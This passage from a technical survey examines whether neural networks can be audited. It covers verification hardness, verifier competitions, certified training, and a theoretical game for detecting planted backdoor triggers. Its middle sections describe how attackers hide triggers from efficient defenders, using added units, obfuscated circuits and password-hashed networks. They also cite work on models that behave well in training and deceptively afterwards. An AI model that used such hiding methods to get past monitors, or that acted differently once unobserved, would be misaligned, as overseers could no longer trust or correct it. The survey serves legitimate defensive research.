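Froese and colleagues also found two cases in which the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network is tractable. If the auditor measures a change in the input by the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates, the constant is the steepest slope in any single coordinate. They compute it with $2d$ linear programs, two for each coordinate. If the auditor uses the largest absolute change in any coordinate instead, all coordinates can change at once, so there are $2^d$ combinations of signs to try.

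The factor $2^d$ is hard to avoid. In the graph network, moving the inputs on one side of a cut up and the others down at the same rate changes the term for each edge crossing the cut at twice that rate. The constant is therefore twice the weight of the heaviest cut, or 8 for the ring of five nodes. Several groups showed in 2026 that for ordinary Euclidean distance the problem is W[1]-hard, even with one hidden layer and positive output weights. Good approximations are still fixed-parameter tractable.

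### How practical verifiers work

Programs that verify trained networks usually use branch and bound rather than listing all the regions. They compute a proven bound on the output over the whole set of allowed inputs. If this bound is tight enough to prove the property, they are done. Otherwise they split the problem into smaller cases, often unit by unit as Reluplex does, and compute a new bound for each. They stop when every case is settled, when they find an input that violates the property, or when time runs out.

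The exclusive-or network on the unit square is a small example:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-2\,[x_1+x_2-1]_+$$

The first two units have lost their brackets because they are always on or exactly at their folds. To prove that $f$ never exceeds 1, a verifier needs a lower bound on the remaining unit. Writing $z=x_1+x_2-1$, we have $[z]_+\ge\alpha z$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0$, this gives $f\le x_1+x_2$, which can be as large as 2. The verifier could then split on the third unit, which leaves the two linear formulas from the first section, neither of which exceeds 1. But choosing $\alpha=\tfrac12$ makes the split unnecessary, because then

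$$f\le x_1+x_2-(x_1+x_2-1)=1$$

Good choices of this kind can greatly reduce the number of cases to check in a large network. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, speeds up verification by using linear constraints to shrink the region left to search. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year from 2021 to 2025.

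*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition of a competition meant to measure verifiers' speed and scalability under equal conditions. The organisers run all tools on the same type of cloud hardware, with networks and properties in standard formats, but developers choose the settings for their own tools. The results therefore show the performance of well-tuned verifiers on selected benchmarks, not how often a verifier would succeed on networks that an adversary built to defeat it.

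Worst-case bounds predict benchmark performance poorly. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each. The enumeration bound for this size is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$ steps, yet Reluplex proved several properties of these networks.

One reason verification can be easier is that properties often concern a small region of inputs. A unit needs a case split only if its fold passes through that region. If 980 of 1,000 units stay on or stay off throughout the region, the other 20 leave at most $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, and good bounds can eliminate most of them. In the shifted cut network, however, every unit remains undecided no matter how small the region is.

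The simplest bounds are also loose on the cut networks. Consider a graph with 60 nodes in which every pair is joined by an edge of weight 1. On the unit cube, a verifier that bounds each unit separately can only limit each $|x_i-x_j|$ to at most 1, so its limit for the output is 1,770. The true maximum is 900, from a cut with 30 nodes on each side. A person can find this maximum by hand because the graph is symmetric, but a verifier that relies on splitting may have to consider a huge number of cases before its limit falls to 900.

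The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A large network with few undecided units can be easier to verify than a cut network with 60 inputs. Verification methods still have to scale, as Bollig stresses, because networks can have millions of parameters.

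## Detecting a hidden trigger, and how it relates to learning

Someone who runs a network may only need a warning when an incoming input is a trigger, whereas a verifier has to rule out every bad input in advance. The game from the first section models this detection task, and Christiano and colleagues worked out when the defender can win it.

### The game, move by move

The functions in the game map $n$ input bits to 0 or 1. A network fits this format if we count a positive output as 1 and any other output as 0. Both players know which class the functions come from, and the attacker also knows the defender's method.

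The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ and an original function $f$. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from $D$. Next, the attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on a random input from $D$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input from $D$ or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and should accept the first pair and reject the second.

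The defender can also evaluate the function on further random inputs. If $f^*$ breaks the rule about where it may differ, the defender wins. A class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. Blind guessing wins half the time. A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender by restricting the attacker.

For functions with real-valued outputs, Christiano and colleagues suggest a similar rule, which requires the mean squared difference between $f$ and $f^*$ to be at most $\varepsilon$ and their difference at the trigger to be at least 1. With Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, the attacker can meet this rule by adding a single unit. Suppose there are 400 inputs and the trigger $x^*$ has the typical length of 20. Let $u$ be the unit vector that points towards $x^*$. The attacker adds $[\,u\cdot x-19\,]_+$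 to the network, which outputs 1 at the trigger. For a random input, $u\cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian number and exceeds 19 with a probability of about $10^{-80}$, so testing on random inputs would not reveal the unit.

### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose the attacker could choose the trigger, each function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one of the $2^n$ inputs, and $D$ is uniform. The attacker picks two random inputs $a$ and $b$, makes the original function output 1 only at $a$ and the altered function output 1 only at $b$, and uses $a$ as the trigger. The two functions differ only at $a$ and $b$. Whichever function the defender receives, it outputs 1 at a single random input, and the accompanying input is an unrelated random one on which it almost certainly outputs 0, so the defender can only guess.

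Under the actual rules, the attacker fixes $f$ before $x^*$ is drawn, so $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 at $x^*$, and the altered function must output 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the given function outputs 1 on the given input, and will almost never be wrong.

The order of the moves also matters. If the attacker could choose $f$ after seeing a random trigger, the same trick would work, because the attacker could start from a function with a peculiarity at $x^*$ and remove the peculiarity.

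*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the game originated, explains that drawing the trigger at random is a simplification. ARC is concerned about a model that behaves well in training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. Such signs would depend on the model's own reasoning, so a defence that relies on a random trigger might not work against them.

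### VC dimension and the rarity of the trigger

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, meaning that its functions can label those points with 0s and 1s in every possible way.

For example, a single threshold unit with two inputs outputs 1 on one side of a line and 0 on the other. Such units shatter the corners of a triangle, because a line can produce all eight labellings of the corners. They cannot shatter any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. With the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, which is the exclusive-or labelling. The class of functions that output 1 at exactly one point has VC dimension 1, because shattering two points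 would require a function that outputs 1 at both.

For a class with VC dimension $v$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence lies between

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-15v\varepsilon\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\tfrac12(v-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

With $v=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, this is between 98.5% and 99.95%. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/999$, the defender can do no better than guess.

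The proof of the upper limit uses an attacker who takes $v$ points that the class shatters. The distribution $D$ gives probability $\varepsilon$ to each of $v-1$ of them and puts the rest on the last point. The attacker labels the $v-1$ points by fair coin tosses, then flips the label at the trigger to alter the function. Flipping a random label doesn't change its distribution, so the defender learns nothing from the label.

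The lower limit comes from a defence that relearns the function repeatedly and takes a majority vote. With the same numbers, the defender runs 2,000 rounds. In each round, it draws about 200,000 fresh random inputs, labels them with the given function, and uses these examples to predict the label of the given input. It rejects if most predictions disagree with the given function's output.

Suppose the function is the altered one. A batch of 200,000 inputs contains a changed input with probability at most $1/5$. If it contains none, its labels are exactly those of the original function. A prediction method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then has an error rate of at most $1{,}000/200{,}000$, or 0.5%, on a random input. This guarantee covers the trigger because the trigger is a random input. An attacker who could choose the trigger might put it where the predictor tends to be wrong. Counting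 all the errors, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

The defender can also smooth out the alteration without relearning, by drawing a random function $h$ from the class in a way that favours functions close to the given function $f'$. The weight of $h$ is proportional to $\exp(-m\,|h-f'|)$, where $|h-f'|$ is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. Replacing $f$ by $f^*$ changes these probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$, or about 7.4 for $m=1/\varepsilon$. So if $h$ rarely differs from $f$ on a random input, it will probably agree with $f$ at the trigger even when the defender starts from $f^*$. With suitable starting weights, a single draw gives the same confidence as the vote, up to a logarithmic factor.

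### Defence in polynomial time

The prediction method used in the vote takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if some method runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$ and reaches confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial in the same quantities.

A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in it from exactly labelled random examples, to any desired accuracy and confidence, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Every such class is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the vote and replaces the slow prediction method with the efficient learner. For 99% confidence, the defender runs the learner with the error and failure probability each set to $1/1200$, and takes 922 votes. If the learner needs a million examples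 for this, the argument works for $\varepsilon$ up to about $2\times10^{-7}$.

The converse is false, at least if all programs can look up entries in a huge shared table of random bits. A counterexample is a class of $2^n$ functions, each of which reads its outputs from its own part of the table. Any two of them differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no valid alteration and the defender can always accept. But an efficient learner cannot search through $2^n$ unrelated functions. The class is still a counterexample without the shared table, but then nobody could evaluate its functions in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give a counterexample that can be evaluated in polynomial time.

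The defence is trivial here because the attacker has no way to insert a trigger. We can make this possible by letting each function override its output on a single input, which is stated openly in the function's description. The class remains hard to learn, but the defender only has to check whether the given input matches the one in the description.

### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence without learning. A tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the tree has at most $s$ leaves. The defender follows the given input to its leaf, counts the number $k$ of different bits tested on the way, and rejects if $2^{-k}\le\delta/s$.

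A random input reaches a leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. Together, the leaves that would cause a rejection therefore receive at most a fraction $\delta$ of random inputs, so the defender rarely rejects the original tree.

Let the trigger reach depth $k$ in the original tree and depth $k^*$ in the altered one. Any input that agrees with the trigger on every bit tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees differ on it too. At least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs agree in this way, so $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Since the trigger is random, $k$ is probably small, and then $k^*$ must be large. With 1,000 leaves and $\delta=0.01$, the defender rejects inputs that reach depth 17 or more. If $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$, a trigger at depth 16 or less in the original tree is at depth 18 or more in the altered one.

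This defence uses no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once, so it is much faster than any learner could be. But this speed advantage does not show that defence is possible where learning is not, because nobody knows whether small decision trees are efficiently learnable from uniform random examples.

Looking for unusual activity inside a function can fail if the attacker can rewrite it. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read, which for four bits alters the formula "$x_3$ and $x_4$" to

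$$\big((x_1\lor x_4x_2)\,x_2\lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3$$

This simplifies to $x_1x_2x_3\lor x_4x_3$, which differs from the original only on the input 1110. In the $n$-bit version, the formulas still differ on only one input. But on random inputs, every gate of the altered formula receives every combination of values with probability at least $1/8$, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any one gate.

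### Circuits that hide their triggers

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable, meaning that an attacker can beat any efficient defence. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that if two circuits behave identically, no efficient test can distinguish their rewritten versions. Cryptographers constructed one in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

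The attack also uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The attacker can use the function's secret key to make a punctured key, which computes the function everywhere except at $x^*$. The value at $x^*$ looks like a uniformly random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key.

The original circuit is an obfuscated version of the function with its full key. The altered circuit is an obfuscated version with the punctured key and the wrong bit for $x^*$, so its output differs only on that input. The proof uses an intermediate circuit, also obfuscated, with the punctured key and the correct bit. It computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable to a polynomial-time defender. It differs from the altered circuit only in the stored bit, and the punctured key does not reveal which value is correct. The defender can therefore do only negligibly better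 than guessing whether the circuit was altered.

ReLU networks can simulate such circuits gate by gate, for example by computing "$a$ and $b$" as $[a+b-1]_+$. So, under the same assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size ReLU networks is not efficiently defendable either. But the simulation needs many layers, so this attack does not rule out an efficient defense for networks with one hidden layer.

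### One hidden layer

Only computing time, not the VC dimension, limits the defender at this depth. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers is at most a constant times $WL\log W$. A network with 400 inputs and 802 hidden units has about 320,000 weights. If we ignore the constants, the bound is about 6 million, and a defender with unlimited time reaches 99% confidence once $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-10}$.

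The theorem that learning implies defence does not help with the full class. Klivans and Sherstov's hardness result for intersections of halfspaces carries over to it, because on whole-number inputs the network

$$\tfrac12-\sum_i\,[-g_i(x)]_+$$

is positive exactly when every whole-number test value $g_i(x)$ is at least zero. So if their lattice assumption holds, one-hidden-layer networks are not efficiently PAC learnable for every distribution. This removes one route to a defence. It does not show that every other route fails.

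The triangle-wave networks from the lattice proof illustrate the difference. Fix the wave at frequency 40, multiply its height by 4 so that it runs from $-1$ to 1, and let only the direction $w$ vary. To change the output by 1 at a trigger of length 20, the attacker has to move $w$ by at least $1/(4\cdot40\cdot20)=1/3200$. But this already changes the output on a typical random input by about 0.05, a mean squared difference of 0.0025, and larger moves change it more. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ the attacker has no valid alteration, and the defender can always accept. Yet finding $w$ from noisy examples is as hard as a lattice problem. (The theorem about PAC learning concerns exact labels, with which these networks are probably easy to learn, so they do not refute its converse.)

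If we allow one extra unit in any direction, the attacker can use $[\,u\cdot x-19\,]_+$ again. But the defender can read the weights, find the one unit that is not parallel to the rest, and reject the given input if it switches that unit on and a random input almost never would. In an arbitrary network, the attacker could try to spread the alteration over many units, and it is unclear whether an efficient defender could still find it. The defender can't simply copy the decision-tree test and reject inputs from improbable linear regions, because there are more than $10^{59}$ possible regions and almost every random input may come from an improbable one.

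### When the inputs are Gaussian

In the theorem as stated, the attacker chooses the input distribution, so a learner that works only for Gaussian inputs is not enough. If the rules fix the distribution, the learner only needs to work for that one. Christiano and colleagues adapt their proof in this way for uniform inputs.

When outputs are real-valued, the altered network may differ slightly from the original on every input, so random examples no longer miss the alteration. The defender should be able to solve this as in the lattice proof, by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the outputs before relearning. The total variation distance between a batch of $m$ examples from $f^*$ and a batch from $f$ is then at most $m\sqrt\varepsilon/2\sigma$. With 10,000 examples, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-14}$, this is 0.005, so a learner that tolerates the noise returns predictors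 with almost the same distribution in both cases. By this argument, positive sums of ReLUs without biases are efficiently defendable under Gaussian inputs if their outputs have bounded size and the 2026 learning theorems for them are correct.

Learning from queries gives a defence for decision trees under uniform inputs, because each query of the known learner is a uniformly random input and so almost certainly misses the alteration. One-hidden-layer networks are also learnable from queries, and a defender who has the weights can answer any query, but the same defence may fail for them. The query learner of Chen and colleagues searches for folds along lines, so it might find the folds that the attacker added and reproduce the altered output at the trigger, which would make its predictor useless for defence.

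The defender in the game always has a particular input to judge. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered a defender who has only the network. They proved in 2022 that, under a lattice assumption, a one-hidden-layer network with cosine units and random hidden weights can be changed in a way that no efficient test of its weights reveals.

### Later work on other versions of the problem

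Attackers who can only tamper with training data are weaker than the attacker in the game. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who installs a rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of training examples. If training succeeds, the trained model predicts which inputs are triggers, so the training procedure is a learner for the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to recover any rule the attacker could install.

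Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when recovering the rule meant solving a learning-with-rounding problem. However, an attacker who writes the weights directly does not have to learn the rule, and one hidden layer is enough to compute learning-with-rounding labels. Kaneko's defender also needs many labelled triggers, while the defender in the game sees at most one.

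*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the trigger but instead restricts the true labels. The defender replaces the model's output with a trustworthy one, without trying to detect anything. If the true labels are close to a linear function, the defender picks two random points on a line segment that starts at the given input, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. The model is probably correct at both, so extending the line between its outputs gives a value for the given input. Repeating this and taking the median protects against occasional bad points.

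The folds of a ReLU network can make this method fail. Suppose the given input to the exclusive-or network is $(0,0)$, where the correct output is 0, and the two points are $(0.6,0.6)$ and $(0.8,0.8)$. Both points lie beyond the fold $x_1+x_2=1$, and the outputs there are 0.8 and 0.4. Extending the line back to $(0,0)$ therefore gives 2. Most random pairs from the unit square give a value above 0 at this input, so taking the median does not help. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar methods for labels close to polynomials and to Boolean functions with a few large Fourier coefficients, but these do not cover one-hidden-layer ReLU networks in general.

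*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has a universal trigger, a patch of fixed input values that forces every input containing it into a chosen class. This problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of problems about whether some choice works against every response. Researchers believe this class is harder than NP. With an empty patch, the problem becomes ordinary verification, so it is at least coNP-hard for one hidden layer. These results do not establish whether a defender can judge a single given input.

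It therefore appears to be an open question whether one-hidden-layer networks are efficiently defendable against every distribution. Christiano and colleagues ask whether Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. If they are, so are one-hidden-layer networks, because these circuits can add, multiply and compare numbers and can therefore evaluate any such network on inputs written in bits. Conversely, a proof that the networks cannot be efficiently defended would show that the circuits cannot be either.

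## Does hardness at this depth rule out auditing every useful class?

The hardness of verification suggests a sweeping argument against auditing neural networks at all:

1. An audit of a class of networks must be efficient and must answer correctly for every network in the class.
2. Unless P = NP, one-hidden-layer networks have no such audit, even for the simple property that the output never exceeds a limit.
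3. Every useful class of networks contains the one-hidden-layer networks or can imitate them.
4. Therefore, unless P = NP, no useful class has such an audit.

The conclusion follows if "imitate" means that a fast program can translate any one-hidden-layer network into an equivalent member of the class. We could then audit a one-hidden-layer network by translating it and applying the audit for the class to the result. Premise 2 is a theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1 or premise 3, and there are good reasons to reject both.

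Premise 2 is limited because NP-hardness does not imply that networks of a fixed size are hard to audit. The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report on includes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, written as networks with one hidden layer of at most 700 units. Ordinary SAT solvers settle formulas of this size easily, and the competition uses the formulas to catch bugs in verifiers because the right answers are known.

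But an adversary can build networks that are much harder to audit. The adversary picks a secret password, computes its hash with a standard function such as SHA-256, and writes the statement "this input has that hash" as a 3-SAT formula. Sälzer and Lange's construction turns the formula into a network with on the order of a million hidden units, whose output exceeds its limit only near inputs that encode a password with that hash. The adversary already knows such an input, but an auditor could find one only by breaking the hash function.

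### Hardness passes to larger classes only

If a class of networks is hard to learn or verify, so is every class that contains it, but its subclasses may be easy. The following table gives an example for each combination of easy and hard. Learning here means learning from noisy labels on random Gaussian inputs, and verifying means checking an upper limit on the output.

| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
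|---|---|---|
| **Easy to learn** | a single neuron | positive sums on a cube |
| **Hard to learn** | triangle-wave networks | general signed networks |

A single neuron $[w\cdot x+b]_+$ reaches its maximum on the unit cube when the inputs with positive weights are 1 and the others are 0. If it has no bias, the average of label times input is $w/2$, which reveals the weights. The triangle-wave and positive-sum entries come from the lattice proof and from maximum cut. General signed networks include both families, so they inherit both kinds of hardness. All the other entries are subclasses of general signed networks, and three of them are easy in at least one respect even though the general class is hard.

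Premise 3 is therefore plausible for an architecture with freely chosen weights, but much less so for the networks that people would want to use. Some useful networks, for example, have few inputs, which makes it easier to list all their linear regions. One set of problems in the competition has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that a network's safety condition holds in every state within given bounds, not just near some test data.

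Not every restriction makes verification easy. Bournez and colleagues show that it is coNP-complete even for networks with three units per layer when the only allowed inputs are numbers that encode true-or-false assignments.

A class can also be able to represent every function that a ReLU network computes and still be easy to check. An example is the two-level lattice network (these lattices have nothing to do with the grids of points in cryptography). It takes some linear functions $\ell_i$ and some groups $S_j$ of them, and computes

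$$f(x)=\max_j\;\min_{i\in S_j}\;\ell_i(x)$$

The output exceeds a limit $c$ somewhere if and only if some group has an input where all its $\ell_i$ exceed $c$. Checking this takes one linear program per group, so a network with 64 groups needs 64 linear programs, whatever the number of inputs. On the unit square, the exclusive-or network from the first section computes the minimum of $x_1+x_2$ and $2-x_1-x_2$, which form a single group. These two always sum to 2, so they can't both exceed 1, and the output therefore never exceeds 1.

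Every continuous piecewise linear function can be written in this form, but the result may be very long. A fast translation from one-hidden-layer networks into this form would make those networks easy to verify too, so no such translation exists unless P = NP. "Can imitate" in premise 3 must therefore mean more than "can represent".

Lower limits on lattice networks are still hard to check. The clause "A or not B or C" can be written as a group of the functions $1-x_A$, $x_B$ and $1-x_C$, whose minimum is below $1/2$ exactly when rounding the inputs makes the clause true. The maximum of these minimums over all clauses falls below $1/2$ for some input if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so checking a lower limit of $1/2$ would decide satisfiability. Whether this class is auditable therefore depends on which property the auditor needs to check.

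### Training networks so that they can be checked

Premise 1 requires an audit to recognise every safe network as safe. An auditor could instead approve a network only if someone can prove that it has the required property. This auditor never approves an unsafe network but rejects some safe ones. It rejects the password network without anyone having to search for the bad input. NP-hardness doesn't rule out this policy, but the policy's usefulness depends on whether good networks with proofs exist.

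Certified training tries to produce them. It usually relies on interval bound propagation, which follows a whole range of inputs through the network and computes a range for each unit. The exclusive-or network

$$[x_1]_++[x_2]_+-2\,[x_1+x_2-1]_+$$

shows how crude this is. On the unit square, each of the three ReLUs lies between 0 and 1, so the interval method can only conclude that the output is at most $1+1-0=2$. But the network

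$$1-[x_1+x_2-1]_+-[1-x_1-x_2]_+$$

has exactly the same outputs on the square, and the same method gives a limit of $1-0-0=1$, which is correct. How hard a network is to check thus depends on its weights as well as on the function it computes. The competition includes a tool called ReluSplitter that exploits this in the other direction, rewriting a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify.

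Training can steer towards weights that give tight intervals. Many current methods minimise a mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on the worst input that an attack finds near each training example, and $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the loss according to the interval bounds. The attack may miss the true worst case, so $L_{\text{attack}}$ is too low, while $L_{\text{interval}}$ is too high. The weight $\alpha$ controls how much accuracy the training gives up to make the network provable.

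Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured this trade-off for image classifiers in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first trained a "teacher" network only to resist attacks, then trained a second network with the same architecture to imitate the teacher on attacked images while keeping its own interval bounds tight. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right label under every allowed change. In the table, a change of 2/255 means each colour value can move by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

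| Test images | Allowed change | Teacher's accuracy | Certified network's accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (more classes) | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

Compared with the teacher, accuracy barely fell on digits, but it fell by 9 to 20 percentage points on the photos in CIFAR-10. The full loss is larger, because training the teacher to resist attacks had already lowered its accuracy somewhat. The teachers were also almost impossible to certify. For each one, the verifier spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and proved nothing. Yet on CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, a standard suite of attacks failed to fool the teacher on 72% of images, so many of those images may well be safe even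 though no one can prove it.

Ladner and colleagues list slightly better networks. One classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of 2/255. A wider version classifies 85.4% correctly, but its certified accuracy is only 60.3% because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images. Of 60,000 checks across six such networks, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

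These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out that researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, every method they compared gave worse trade-offs between accuracy and certified accuracy. They also found that progress has stalled for changes of 8/255, where the original interval method is still competitive if carefully tuned.

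Certified training therefore partly answers premise 1. Each proof covers only one image and changes to it that are too small for most people to notice. A user with enough time could run the verifier again on each new image as it arrives.

### Proofs that someone else can check

Approving only proven networks also requires trusting the verifier. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. One early prototype accounted for 955 of these cases, while the winner had one among more than 3,000 solved problems. Verifiers are complicated programs, and most use rounded arithmetic for speed.

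A verifier can instead produce a proof that a much simpler program checks. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, describe such proofs as trees that record how the verifier split the problem into cases. To prove that the first exclusive-or network never exceeds 1 on the unit square, we can split on the third unit and write $s=x_1+x_2$:

- If the unit is off, then $s\le 1$ and the output is $s$. A violation would need $s>1$, which is a contradiction.
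- If the unit is on, then $s\ge 1$ and the output is $2-s$. A violation would need $2-s>1$, and adding the two inequalities gives $2>2$.

Every closed case comes with a list of multipliers. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the tree covers every case.

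*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that this helps only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees itself. Checkers don't always meet that condition. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker that came with the verifier Marabou was part of the same program and, like the verifier, used rounded arithmetic. Other researchers have since built a checker that is proven correct.

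The main difficulty is the size of these trees. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing them can take a lot of memory even for small networks. Isac and colleagues removed intermediate results that the final proof didn't need, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The trees can still grow exponentially with the number of units. Ladner and colleagues mention a longer-term goal of requiring proofs of safety from all competitors.

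The original argument could still be defended by showing that no capable network has a short proof of safety, but no theorem comes close to that. Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short proof in any proof system, but a developer only needs a proof for one network that is good enough to use. The results on photos give some support to the worry that capable networks lack short proofs, since nobody could certify the more accurate teachers, but this may only reflect the limits of current verifiers.

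*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a more fundamental limit on verification, which depends on how much information an instance contains and would remain even with unlimited computing power. That limit can't be the obstacle to proving a bound on a ReLU network's output. Checking every linear region proves any true bound in a finite number of steps, so the only question is how long the proof has to be.

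### Estimating an average failure rate

Another way to weaken premise 1 is to accept an audit that is correct only about averages. The auditor draws random inputs, runs the network and counts the failures. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed failure rate $\hat p$ is far from the true rate $p$ after $n$ independent samples:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

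To be within 0.01 of the true rate with 99% confidence, the auditor needs $n\ge\ln(200)/(2\cdot0.01^2)$, or about 26,500 samples. This number doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so auditing the password network needs no more samples than auditing a single neuron.

Estimating the fraction of encoded assignments that give an output of zero takes a few seconds if an error of 0.01 is acceptable. But Bournez and colleagues show that counting these assignments exactly is #P-complete for networks with only three units per layer, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula.

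But sampling misses rare failures. If the network fails on one input in a billion, the chance that 26,500 samples include a failure is less than 0.003%. If none of the samples fails, the auditor can conclude with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5,800. The auditor would need about 4.6 billion samples to have a 99% chance of seeing even one failure. Yet a service that ran this network on a billion inputs a day would fail about once a day. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also says that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but can miss rare events.

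Whether an average failure rate is enough depends on the harm. It is what an insurer needs for small, independent mistakes, but it is of little use if a single failure is catastrophic or if an adversary can choose the rare inputs that cause failures. For planted triggers, the defence game of Christiano and colleagues sets an intermediate standard, in which the defender only has to recognise a trigger when it arrives.

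### From output limits to goals

Premise 2 is about a very simple kind of property. Some other properties reduce to it. Fairness is one that Bollig mentions, meaning for example that a network's decision on a loan does not depend on some sensitive feature $s$. If $s$ is 0 or 1, the auditor can check whether

$$f(x,1)-f(x,0)$$

always stays between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. This difference is itself a one-hidden-layer network with at most twice as many units. Until this year, the competition's standard format couldn't express properties that involve two runs of the same network. The new version can.

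Other properties are harder to state. The competition has two networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units that classify sentences, one for medical questions and one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Each network takes a sentence as a list of 30 numbers. To test whether a network handles rephrased sentences correctly, the benchmark's designers generate variants of a sentence, convert them to numbers and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then has to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. But some rephrasings may lie outside the box, and almost none of the points inside correspond to any sentence, so a proof about the box would only suggest that the network handles rephrased sentences correctly.

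A claim about a system's goals, such as that it never tries to deceive its users, is even harder to specify formally than "the picture shows a dog". Nobody has written it as a set of allowed inputs and outputs, so the NP-hardness theorem doesn't directly apply to it and no existing verifier can check it. Even an efficient audit for output limits wouldn't solve this problem.

### Positions on provable guarantees

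Advocates of guaranteed safe AI mostly avoid the argument by auditing something other than the network. David Dalrymple and others set out this approach in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. If an AI system designs a controller or writes a program, the proof can be about the controller or program. The network that produced it can then be opaque, because the verifier will reject a wrong proof.

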